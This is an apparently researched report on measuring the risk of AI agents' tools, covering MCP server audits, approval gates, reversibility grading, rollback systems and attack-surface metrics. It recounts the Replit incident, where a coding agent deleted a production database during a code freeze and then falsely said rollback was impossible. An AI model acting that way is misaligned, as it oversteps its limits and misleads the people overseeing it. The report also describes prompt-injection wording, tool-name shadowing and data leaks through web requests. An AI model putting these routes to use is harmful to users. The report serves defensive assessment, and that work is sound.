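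The scanner flagged 833 servers. In one, a charting tool executed part of its input as program code. Judging by its description, the tool belonged in the narrow class, but anyone who controlled that input could do whatever the server's account could do. Such flaws widen an agent's effective permissions without changing its tool list or its scopes.

The figure of 833 is hard to convert into a rate. It comes from the four registries only, so dividing it by 67,057 would be wrong. It may also include duplicates, because it adds up the registries' totals and some listings point to the same project. Li and Gao give rates from 1.2 percent in one registry to 4.4 percent in another, but they divide the number of flagged servers by what they describe as the number of extracted tools. Either that number counts servers or the rates mix units. They checked 41 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37,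 a precision of 90 percent, but this does not measure how many flawed servers the scanner missed. The scanner covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it cannot extract tools that a program adds from a list while running.

Li and Gao also searched descriptions for wording meant to direct the model, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. They found 18 suspicious servers, most of which researchers or teachers had published as demonstrations. A search for fixed phrases would miss a more carefully worded attack, so the low count is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

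Testing live servers shows how people deploy them. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) gathered addresses from eleven sources, including registries, code sites and services that scan the internet, and sent MCP's opening message to each. Over four rounds in July 2026, 640 different servers responded correctly, and Padilla ran automated security tests on 414 of them. Padilla writes that Li and Gao's analysis stopped at registry entries and that they never contacted a running server. The second claim is fair, but their scanner did examine the code.

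Padilla's best-known figure is that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8 percent, did not use OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth may still require a key or another kind of token. A direct measure exists for the third round, when 106 of 464 servers, or 23 percent, exposed tools without requiring any credential. Padilla also tested only servers that were open to the public and dropped those that refused every probe, so the 91.8 percent probably overstates the problem further.

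Padilla also counted 687 tools across the 640 servers that offered to run commands with no authentication. That count rests on the tools' names, descriptions and declared arguments, so it has some of the same weaknesses as an audit of descriptions. The 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla confirmed by hand and reported to the servers' maintainers are stronger evidence. Padilla worked alone and has not measured how often the automated tests raise false alarms, so the totals for each type of flaw are provisional.

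Of the 464 servers that responded on 21 July, 193 did not respond three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly, but a list of live servers evidently goes out of date within days. The sample is also small compared with the more than 21,000 public MCP addresses that the scanning company Censys counted in May 2026, and it excludes all servers that run on the user's own machine.

None of these audits shows which scopes servers request. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how scopes can build up when developers add one for each new feature and don't remove it when they drop the feature. An assessor can check a particular server for these leftover scopes against the providers' scope tables.

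### Approval in the applications that use the servers

A server offers tools, but the application that connects to it decides which ones the agent can call and whether a person has to approve the call first. With the same payment server, one agent may therefore be able to pay an invoice by itself while another can only propose the payment.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, measured how often applications include such controls. They ran 46 searches on GitHub, dropped projects with fewer than ten stars, and had GPT-5 sort the remaining 6,990 by type, which led to a final set of 1,723 applications. GPT-5 mini then searched each application's code for three controls. An approval gate pauses a tool call until the user allows or refuses it. An allow list lets the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. Logging records what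 the agent did but does not block any action.

Majeed and colleagues found logging in 90.8 percent of applications, allow lists in 77.2 percent and approval gates in 37.2 percent. The most common arrangement, in 40.0 percent, was an allow list and logging without an approval gate. Another 20.0 percent had neither an allow list nor an approval gate, so the agent could call every tool on every connected server. If one of these applications connects to a server with a deletion tool, the agent can use it without anyone's approval.

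The classifier agreed with human labels 98.3 percent of the time on 50 applications and 96.5 percent of the time on another 30, excluding cases where its answer was uncertain. However, it received at most 20 files for each question, and long files were cut short. It could have missed an approval gate in a file it did not receive, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 37.2 percent. An approval gate in the code may also be optional. In one application that Majeed and colleagues describe, a user can permanently allow a tool, and the agent then calls it without asking again.

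The study gives every application equal weight, regardless of how many users it has. In 2025, Li and Gao examined four well-known applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that all asked for confirmation by default, although users could turn on automatic execution. A randomly chosen agent in use may therefore be more likely to face an approval step than a randomly chosen application on GitHub.

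Applications can also run a different tool from the one the model chose. When Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers whose tools had the same name, Cursor always ran the tool that came first in its list. *From Docs to Descriptions* reports that 73 percent of the servers in its sample have repeated tool names. When several servers share a session, an assessor should check for duplicate names and make a harmless call to confirm which tool responds.

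### Comparing one server with the baseline

Suppose the online shop packages the support agent's six tools as one MCP server and wants to know whether the server is unusually powerful. The assessor should sort the tools by Stein's definitions and decide what to compare them with.

Four of the six tools, or 67 percent, are action tools. That is well above the 36.0 percent of published tools that are action tools, but close to their 64.8 percent share of downloads. The first figure reflects what publishers offer and the second what developers install. If the assessor drew six tools at random from the published tools in Stein's data, four or more would be action tools about 13 percent of the time. Real six-tool servers have four or more action tools more often than that, because tools on the same server tend to resemble one another. The result justifies a closer look, but six tools are too few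 to support a finding. Other customer-service servers would be a better comparison group, if the assessor can collect enough of them.

A baseline also shows only what is common. Most of the servers Padilla tested lacked OAuth, but that does not make its absence acceptable on a server that issues refunds. Comparing servers with a baseline is more useful for setting priorities. An assessor with forty servers to review could start with those that have general-purpose action tools, then those that need no credential, then those with more action tools than similar servers.

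*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a toolkit for examining a single server. It searches the code of Python servers for risky capabilities, then runs the server in an isolated container, sends it varied inputs and monitors what it does. The assessor can compare the results with what each tool needs. The get_customer tool, for instance, should contact only the customer database. If it also connects to an unfamiliar address, the publisher should explain why before the shop installs the server. A clean run shows only that the test inputs triggered nothing suspicious.

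The assessment applies only to the version of the server that was reviewed. Some common installation commands fetch the newest version every time the server starts, so the shop should pin the reviewed version and repeat the comparison before each update. It should also confirm that the listing still leads to the original publisher. Li and Gao found 516 listings whose publishers had deleted or renamed their GitHub accounts, leaving the old names free for anyone to register. Anyone who registered one could replace the server behind the listing and so change the actions available to every agent that installs it from there.

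## Grading actions by how far they can be undone and what an error costs

The share of a server's tools that can change something doesn't measure how much trouble a wrong change would cause. If the support agent edits the wrong customer's address, an employee can restore the old one, but nobody can restore a customer record that the agent deletes by mistake. An assessor can grade each action by what people could do after a mistake, and then estimate how much harm the mistake would do.

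### Four grades of reversibility

| Grade | What people can do after a mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Return everything to its exact earlier state | A file edit, with a saved copy of the file |
| Restorable with loss | Recover most of the earlier state from a backup | A database, from last night's copy |
| Compensable | Offset the effect with a second action | A ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee |
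| Irreversible | Nothing that recovers the earlier state or makes up for it | A disclosed medical record, a settled bank transfer |

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the actor must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that contains every earlier value may meet the first condition, but it does not meet the second because it does not give anyone the ability to write those values back.

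Waghmare and Sufi use a scale from R0 to R4: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. "Hard to recover" covers anything that needs a human or an outside process to recover, along with changes to access rights and service availability. It therefore mixes how much can be recovered with who has to recover it. If only an administrator can restore a nightly backup, a deletion counts as hard to recover even when almost all the data would come back. Recording the two separately avoids this.

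Published scales also disagree about email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible. The right classification depends on what the email contains. A second message can correct a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's home address to a stranger.

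### Time, authority, detection and cost

Actions with the same grade can carry different risks, so an assessor should record four more facts about each action: how long people have to undo it, who has the authority to do so, how a mistake would be discovered, and who would be harmed by it. The assessor should compare the time limit with how long a mistake could go unnoticed. Keeping old versions for thirty days doesn't help if a wrong edit goes unnoticed until someone complains on the fortieth day. Authority matters most outside working hours, when the only person who can restore a backup may be unavailable.

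The grading procedure has six steps.

1. List every effect of the action, using the widest arguments the system accepts. Include messages, automated processes that the action starts, and people who may see the result.
2. Assume that the call succeeds and turns out to be a mistake. Name the route by which people would recover.
3. Try that route on a copy of the system. Check whether the earlier state returns and whether work that other people did in the meantime survives.
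4. Record the time limit, who can start the recovery, how soon someone would probably notice, and who pays.
5. Give the action the grade of its least reversible effect. If nobody has found a recovery route, grade it irreversible.
6. Repeat the grading when the tool, its arguments or the backup arrangements change.

For the support agent, suppose employees can restore an old version of a record and the shop checks its refunds at the end of each month.

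| Tool | Grade | Time limit and who can undo | How a mistake comes to light | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Changes nothing | Not needed | Only if the contents leak | The customer |
| get_customer | Changes nothing | Not needed | Only if the contents leak | The customer |
| update_customer | Restorable, then irreversible | 30 days, any employee | A complaint or a lost parcel | The shop and the customer |
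| issue_refund | Compensable | No fixed limit, but the customer has to return the money | The monthly check | The shop |
| send_email | Irreversible | Nobody can recall it | A reply, or never | Whoever the email concerns |
| delete_customer | Irreversible | Nobody | The customer's next order | The shop and the customer |

The grade for issue_refund is generous. The shop can ask for its money back, but a customer who refuses keeps up to $200 per refund. If the shop backed up its customer database every night, delete_customer would become restorable with loss, because the backup would lack any orders placed after it was made.

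Zhai and colleagues summarise such grades in a reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The support agent's ratio is 3 out of 6, or 0.5, and the reporting agent's is 1. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that cannot be undone exactly. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the support agent takes three steps and only the email cannot be undone exactly, while the formula predicts at least 1.5 such actions. Like other counts of tools, the ratio does not reflect how often the agent uses each one.

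Assessors may also disagree about individual grades. Sufi reviewed 150 tools that the pair had already graded with AI assistance, and rated 148 of them. These ratings matched the draft grades for 75 tools (51 percent) and were higher for 67. Some of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it, which is a good reason to write those assumptions next to each grade. Because one co-author was approving mostly AI-proposed ratings, the results don't measure how often independent assessors would agree.

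### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to Lemkin's posts reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. A Replit spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, later told the trade publication IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated the answer (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*). Replit responded by making the agent search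 the company's documentation before answering such questions.

The documentation would have helped but might not have settled whether the deletion could be undone. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Replit's guide as describing a rollback that returns an application, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. But the guide refers to the development environment, and the agent had deleted production data. A trial restore before the incident would have shown for certain whether production data could be recovered.

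The same guide warns that a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own. The deletion was therefore restorable with loss, and the loss would have grown with every hour of later work. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand, a rollback a week later would have erased the rebuilt records too.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback system. Separation shrinks the agent's blast radius, and better rollback makes errors in whatever the agent can still reach easier to undo. The account depends on Lemkin's posts and Replit's statements, which agree about the deletion, the wrong answer and the recovery. The nine-second deletion that Jarmak describes, by contrast, left no backups to restore.

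### How arguments and context change the grade

A grade applies to a particular call in a particular environment. Suppose a tool deletes the rows of a database table that match a filter. Deleting one row from a test table that is rebuilt every night is restorable. If the agent passes the production orders table and an empty filter, the same tool deletes every order, which is restorable with loss if there is a recent backup and irreversible if there isn't. Settings outside the call also affect the grade. The irredux developers, whose open-source package decides which agent actions need human review, note that deleting a file from cloud storage is reversible if the storage keeps old versions and irreversible otherwise.

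Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the grade of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the grade for narrow forms of the call. A rule should recognise something known to be safe, such as the exact name of the test table, rather than rely on the absence of an alarming word. For example, in SQL, the usual language for databases, a command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data.

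Their experiments show that how fully an action can be undone depends on the software and the exact circumstances. They closed browser tabs containing unsent drafts, then used each browser's command to reopen them. In the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, text in a plain form field came back in full. In Safari the same field came back empty, and all three browsers lost unsaved text in a formatted editor. They also tested the usual way of undoing a commit in Git, a system that records versions of software. Undoing an ordinary commit restored everything they measured, but undoing a commit that completed an unfinished merge of two versions lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. An assessor who had tested only ordinary commits would have graded committing as more reversible than it is.

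The grade for reading depends on context more than the grade for any other action, because reading becomes irreversible once private data is disclosed. A get_customer call leaves nothing to undo unless the support agent then emails the customer's address to a stranger. Fetching a web page can also disclose data, because the URL may contain private text that whoever runs the site can read.

Waghmare and Sufi built a check for this. Once an agent has read data, the check treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded test runs of a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The check would have paused all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the responsible action, while a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have paused 18. The check caught the other 11 only because it treats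 web page requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simple rule asked for approval 1,895 times and the check added nine requests, an increase of about half a percent. Both rules would therefore interrupt the agent's work.

### What an error costs

Two actions with the same grade can differ widely in what a mistake costs. A simple estimate for one call is:

expected error cost = probability of error × (repair cost + loss that nobody can repair)

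Suppose the support agent deletes the wrong customer's record once in every 1,000 deletions. An employee paid $30 an hour spends two hours rebuilding the record from old invoices and emails, which costs $60. The shop loses another $140 in compensation and lost sales because nobody can reconstruct the order history and loyalty points. The expected error cost is 0.001 × ($60 + $140), or 20 cents per deletion.

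Suppose the agent gets one edit in 100 wrong. If an employee hears about the mistake within 30 days, they can restore the old version in ten minutes, which costs $5, and nothing is lost. If the shop caught every wrong edit in time, the expected cost per edit would be 0.01 × $5, or 5 cents. If it catches only 80 percent, and each of the others costs $200 like a wrong deletion, the average mistake costs 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $200, or $44, and the expected cost per edit is 44 cents. An edit, which can be undone, then costs more than twice as much on average as a deletion, which can't, because the agent gets edits wrong more often and the shop doesn't always notice in time. Catching 95 percent of wrong edits in time would cut the expected cost to about 15 cents.

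The calculation can also estimate how much changing a tool would save. Zhai and colleagues argue that only different tools, not a better model or plan, can remove the cost of undoing an action that has already happened. If delete_customer hid a record for 30 days before erasing it, and the shop caught 95 percent of mistakes in that time at a cost of $5 each, the expected cost would fall from 20 cents to about 1.5 cents.

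The probability is usually the least reliable number in the formula, since a shop may have no record of mistaken deletions. An assessor can run the calculation with a low and a high probability and see whether the decision changes. The loss is easy to underestimate. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that the loss from an early mistake in a task with many steps includes the later steps that build on it. For example, a wrong address leads to a misdelivered parcel and then to a replacement. The shop's figure will also leave out harm to customers unless the assessor adds it.

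An average also hides rare disasters. If delete_customer accepted a search filter, one careless call could erase all 10,000 records, a loss of $2 million at $200 each. If that happened once in a million calls, it would add only $2 to the expected cost of each call, even though it might put the shop out of business. A cap on total loss is therefore needed as well.

### MCP's tool annotations

MCP has its own labels that bear on reversibility. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four hints to each tool, which applications can use to decide, for example, whether to ask the user before a call.

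| Hint | Meaning when true | Value to assume when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, and not only add | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True |

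The idempotent hint is mainly useful after a lost connection. The support agent can safely repeat an address change that may or may not have gone through, but repeating a refund may pay the customer twice. (Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, which is closer to MCP's read-only hint.)

A missing label defaults to the worst case, so an unlabelled tool should get the most careful treatment, though the Model Context Protocol project reports that applications vary in how strictly they follow this. A false label is more dangerous than a missing one, because a server's author can mark a tool read-only when it deletes files, and an application that relied on the label might skip its confirmation step. According to the project's software documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, applications should therefore never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from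 an untrusted server. A company that runs both the server and the application knows who wrote the labels and can use them as one input to its rules.

Even accurate hints leave out most of what a reversibility grade contains. The tools update_customer and delete_customer have the same four hints because both change data, can overwrite or remove it, have no further effect when repeated, and stay within the shop's own database. But an employee can undo an edit for 30 days and can never undo a deletion. The hints are also set per tool, not per call, so they are the same whether a call affects a test row or a production table. An MCP working group is considering whether applications should evaluate some annotations when a tool is called.

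Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints of 481 tools into grades on their own scale and compared them with the grades they had drafted from evidence about each tool. The two differed for 118 tools, or 24.5 percent. No combination of hints translates to "compensable", so all 13 tools they had graded that way are among the 118. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether a call would need a person's approval. Grading by the hints would have removed the approval requirement for 20 of these tools and added one for the other 41. Because the drafted grades are themselves unverified, these figures show disagreement and not an error rate.

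### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Researchers studied reversibility long before language models could call tools. In classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some later sequence restores the earlier state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, developed ways for a program to estimate reversibility. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes a 2017 method that trains a second program to return the environment to its starting state. When the second program predicts that it will fail, the first has probably done something irreversible.

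Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed why a yes-or-no test of reversibility is not enough. A robot crossing a room should avoid breaking a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. They subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward, so that a large enough reward can justify an irreversible step. If the penalty depends only on whether the earlier state is still reachable, breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

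Their alternative counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(c, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(b, x) is how easily the agent could reach x from a comparison state b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(c, x) is the same for the current state c. Two vases, each whole or broken, have four possible states, all reachable while both vases are whole. After the robot breaks one vase, two states are out of reach and the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, the penalty is 3/4. The yes-or-no measure gives 1 in both cases.

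The choice of comparison state matters as much as the penalty formula. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalised for any departure from that state learns to take the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its last action, which leaves other people's changes out of the penalty.

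Later methods learn with less human help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a person labels states as reversible or irreversible. An agent that enters an irreversible state can't return to a reversible one, so the person can find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about ten checks for a run of 1,000 steps. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines a running estimate of reversibility with an explicit rollback operation. These methods suit simulated worlds, where an agent can fail repeatedly without doing harm, but a company can't let an agent learn about deletion by deleting real customer records.

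### Undo and rollback for language-model agents

Work on language-model agents since 2025 borrows more from databases, which have long grouped changes into transactions that take effect completely or not at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Some of these revert only the agent's stored facts or an unfinished task, so even fewer undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment. If only the agent's state is restored to a point before it paid a refund, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay it again.

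One approach checks, before the agent acts, whether the action can be undone. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person records which tool reverses or compensates for which, and a program uses these entries to score each action from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, that person's confidence in the entry, and a compensating action scores w × (1 − loss). A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if the person is fully confident and sets the loss from a booking's cancellation fee at 0.3, the booking scores 0.7 and the agent cannot make it.

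Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three fields. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest, and on retail tasks it fell for five of the six. The test rewards completed tasks, so it does not measure how much harm the refusals prevented. The score for each action also has the fault that Krakovna and colleagues found in the yes-or-no penalty, because any irreversible action gets zero, whether it is a text message to one customer or the deletion of every record.

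A second approach is to delay irreversible actions. In Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues' *Atomix* (2026), a holiday-booking agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then writes a confirmation email. The reservations go through at once because the system can cancel them, sometimes for a fee, but the email waits until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test with 500 emails that should go out and 500 that should not, the system released all of the first group and none of the second.

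Mohammadi and colleagues also made individual tool calls fail at random in a retail test. With a 30 percent failure rate, their system completed 17 of 30 tasks and left no unwanted changes behind. Replaying the task from a saved checkpoint did about as well, completing 16 of 30, while the other methods completed no more than 7 percent. The system's advantage over checkpoints therefore comes from holding back irreversible actions. This depends on correct grades, since the system would send an email at once if a developer had labelled that action reversible. Outsiders can also see a reservation before the system cancels it.

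In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep an agent's local changes in a temporary copy and its outgoing messages in a queue, then check the whole task before applying the changes or sending the messages. They built 45 tasks that led to a rule violation. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Their adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, and their own system stopped all 45. Because they designed both the tasks and the adaptations, the comparison may favour their system. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the same principle to data analysis, where a task takes permanent effect only if it meets its stated conditions.

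Undoing an agent's mistake by restoring the old state can cause a new mistake if other people have made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another person change it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that acted only on unchanged files left the agent's mistake in place for a person to deal with. A method that merged the two versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but stopped when they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since, even though the database then looked the same as it had at the start.

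An agent may also have to do the recovery itself. *UndoBench* (2026) separates this ability from ordinary competence, using 36 business workflows and 36 faults. It pairs each run that contains a fault with a fault-free run on the same random seed, and scores recovery only where the agent completed the fault-free run. An agent that fails both runs cannot do the task, so its failure in the run with the fault doesn't measure its ability to recover. If a grade in the support agent's table assumed that the agent would restore an old record by itself, the assessor would need a test of this kind before relying on that grade.

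## Weighting tools by the damage they allow

A table of grades shows which of an agent's actions need attention, but two such tables are hard to compare. A developer checking whether a new version of an agent is more dangerous than the last may prefer a single number. The simplest way to get one is to weight each tool by the damage it allows and add up the weights. Security researchers developed this kind of measure for ordinary software long before agents could call tools, and many of its strengths and faults carry over to agents.

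### The attack surface metric

A system's attack surface is the set of ways in which an adversary can enter it and cause damage. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally. Howard and two colleagues picked 20 features of Windows that attackers had often used, gave each a weight, and added the weights for seven versions of Windows. A later study of Linux used 14 classes of feature but had no basis for weighting them, so it simply counted. Both methods depended on an expert's knowledge of past attacks. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, replaced the experts' lists with definitions that fit any program:

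- An entry point is a function in the program that receives data from outside, either directly or from another function that did. An exit point is one that sends data out.
- A channel is a connection through which outsiders reach the program, such as a network port.
- An untrusted data item is something stored, such as a configuration file, that an entry point reads or an exit point writes. An attacker who can change the file can reach the program through it.

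They show formally that, for the same attacker, a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. Any flaws in the program are easier to exploit or do more harm, though there aren't necessarily more of them.

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) turn these definitions into numbers in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*. They call a plain count of entry points, channels and data items "misleading" because it treats them all as equal, when a function that runs as root (the Unix administrator account, which has unrestricted rights) is more useful to an attacker than one that runs with an ordinary user's rights. They instead weight each item by its damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker can do with it divided by the work needed to gain access to it.

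1. Find the entry and exit points, channels and untrusted data items. Manadhata and colleagues searched the source code for calls to standard functions that read or write data, and watched the running program to see which connections and files it opened.
2. Give each item a number for damage and a number for effort. For a function, damage depends on the privilege it runs with. For a channel, it depends on the protocol, and for a data item, on its type. Effort always depends on the access rights an attacker would need. The numbers should be proportional, so that a privilege that allows three times the damage gets a number three times as large.
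3. Divide damage by effort for each item, and add up the results separately for functions, channels and data.

If d is damage and e is effort, the attack surface is therefore three sums:

(Σ d/e over entry and exit points, Σ d/e over channels, Σ d/e over untrusted data items)

Manadhata and colleagues do not combine the three sums, so an administrator choosing between two mail servers has to decide which matters most. They suggest comparing the sums for functions if the worry is an attacker taking over the machine, and the sums for data if it is the safety of stored email. Manadhata and Wing later presented the measure in a software engineering journal, in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011).

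### One measurement worked through

For Wu-FTPD, a program for transferring files to and from a server, Manadhata and colleagues gave root privilege a damage value of 5 and ordinary user privilege a value of 3. They gave logging in as an ordinary user an effort value of 3, and access as a guest, anonymously or before any login a value of 1.

| Privilege of the function | Access an attacker needs | Entry and exit points | d/e | Contribution |
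|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Ordinary login | 11 | 5/3 | 18.33 |
| Root | None | 39 | 5/1 | 195.00 |
| Ordinary user | Ordinary login | 14 | 3/3 | 14.00 |
| Ordinary user | Anonymous | 14 | 3/1 | 42.00 |
| Ordinary user | Guest | 41 | 3/1 | 123.00 |
| Total | | 119 | | 392.33 |

The 39 entry and exit points that run as root before anyone logs in make up a third of the count and half of the weighted total. If the developers could put all of them behind the login, their contribution would fall from 195 to 65 and the weighted total would fall to 262.33. The plain count would stay at 119 because no functions would be removed.

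The printed total for ProFTPD, Wu-FTPD's rival, is 312.99, but the published counts and weights give 322.00. The discrepancy is larger for Courier, a mail server. Manadhata and colleagues calculate its total as 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3 = 522.00, but the terms add up to 473.67. Neither error changes a ranking, since Wu-FTPD still scores higher than ProFTPD and Courier still scores higher than its rival Cyrus, at about 383.6. Anyone reusing the totals should recompute them from the tables. The totals for the two file-transfer programs are also too low by design, because the search for their entry and exit points covered only functions that exchange data with the outside directly.

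### How much the weights matter

Manadhata and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of numbers is subjective, and they tested its effect. They kept the order of the levels, fixed the lowest privilege at 3 and the lowest access right at 1, and varied the step between adjacent levels from 1 to 20. With a privilege step of 2 and an access step of 17, ProFTPD scores 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a privilege step of 17 and an access step of 6, ProFTPD scores 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, reversing their order.

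The swap happens because ProFTPD has a middle level of privilege, a special account that can reach every file on the server. A bigger step between privilege levels raises the weight of the 39 entry and exit points at that level. Wu-FTPD has no middle level, and its 69 less powerful entry and exit points are at the lowest level, whose value is fixed at 3.

They advise choosing a medium step for privilege and a medium or high step for access rights, so that both affect the result. The ranking can still depend on which medium privilege step is used. With an access step of 10, the published tables give Wu-FTPD the higher score at a privilege step of 8 (929 against 900) and ProFTPD the higher score at a privilege step of 12 (1,260 against 1,249). Their own case study used a privilege step of 1, which they class as low.

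For the mail servers, by contrast, Courier scored higher than Cyrus under almost every choice of weights because it has many more entry and exit points. A ranking that stays the same under every choice of weights may therefore be little more than a ranking by count.

### The evidence for the metric

To test the assumptions behind the metric, Manadhata and colleagues first surveyed twenty experienced Linux administrators by email. Nearly all agreed that functions and channels belong in the measure (95 percent each), and 85 percent agreed about data. Seventy percent accepted the damage potential-effort ratio as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a function, channel or data item, and 20 percent rejected it. Only 45 percent agreed that a channel's protocol indicates its damage potential. The same share agreed about a data item's type, and most of the rest were neutral. Some of those who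 disagreed argued that the damage depends on what the program does with the data it receives. That objection applies well to agents, since an email and a web page are equally dangerous to an agent that follows instructions in either.

The second test used 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. The bulletins rate the severity of flaws, and because many cover several flaws or versions of Windows, they gave 202 observations. Ratings tended to be higher for flaws in functions with higher privilege and lower for flaws that required greater access rights. The metric predicts both results, but the test is partly circular because Microsoft's ratings already took into account a flaw's impact and how hard it was to exploit, which are close to damage and effort. The test shows that the metric is consistent with Microsoft's judgement, which is weaker than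 showing that it predicts attacks.

Manadhata and colleagues say they validated the steps of their method, not particular results such as the ranking of the two file-transfer programs. Their support for particular results is anecdotal. The Sasser worm, for instance, spread through a Windows interface that was open to everyone in Windows 2000 and XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators. The flaw's reach changed with the effort needed to get to it, which is the effect the ratio's denominator is meant to capture.

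### Weighted scores for the three agents

Each part of the metric needs a substitute when applied to an agent. The tool's effect replaces privilege, and whatever stands between untrusted text and the tool call replaces access rights. The support agent's read_ticket tool is an entry point because customers write the tickets, send_email is an exit point, and the ticket form is a channel. A customer record is an untrusted data item if customers can edit parts of it, such as a delivery note.

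Suppose a read-only tool has a damage weight of 1, a tool whose changes people can undo has a weight of 3, and a tool that makes irreversible changes or pays out money has a weight of 5. If nothing restricts any call, effort is 1 for every tool. The support agent then scores 1 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20, the reporting agent scores 20 × 1 = 20, and the coding agent, whose only tool is a shell, scores 5.

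| Weighting | Support agent | Reporting agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 1, undoable write 3, irreversible or money 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| The same, with 10 for irreversible or money | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| First weights, with approval (effort 5) on the support agent's three gravest tools | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| First weights, with effort 3 for the reporting agent | 20 | 6.7 | 5 |

In the first row, the support agent, which can delete customers, ties with the reporting agent, which can change nothing, because the top weight is 5. If the top weight is w, the support agent scores 5 + 3w, which exceeds the reporting agent's 20 only when w is greater than 5. A developer who wanted to show that the support agent was no worse than the reporting agent could pick a weight of 4 or 5 and defend it as reasonable.

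In the third row, an employee has to approve refunds, emails and deletions. An effort value of 5 reduces the score of each of those tools from 5 to 1, so the support agent's score falls from 20 to 8, well below the reporting agent's. The lower score is justified if the system blocks refused calls and the employee reads each request. If the employee approves everything without reading it, effort is close to 1 and the score should go back to about 20. An approved mistake does the same damage in either case.

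Dividing by effort mixes how much harm is possible with how likely it is, so an assessor who wants only the possible damage should report the damage weights on their own and list the approvals next to them. The denominator also describes an attacker's effort, but an agent can delete the wrong customer by mistake with the access rights it already has.

The fourth row applies effort more carefully. Anyone can write to the shop, so text from a stranger reaches the support agent with no effort. The reporting agent reads only internal databases, so an attacker might first need an employee's login to plant text there. If that effort counts as 3, the value Manadhata and colleagues gave an ordinary login, the reporting agent's score drops to 6.7 and the tie disappears. This assumes that no outside text flows into the databases. A stock table with product descriptions written by suppliers would bring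 the effort back towards 1.

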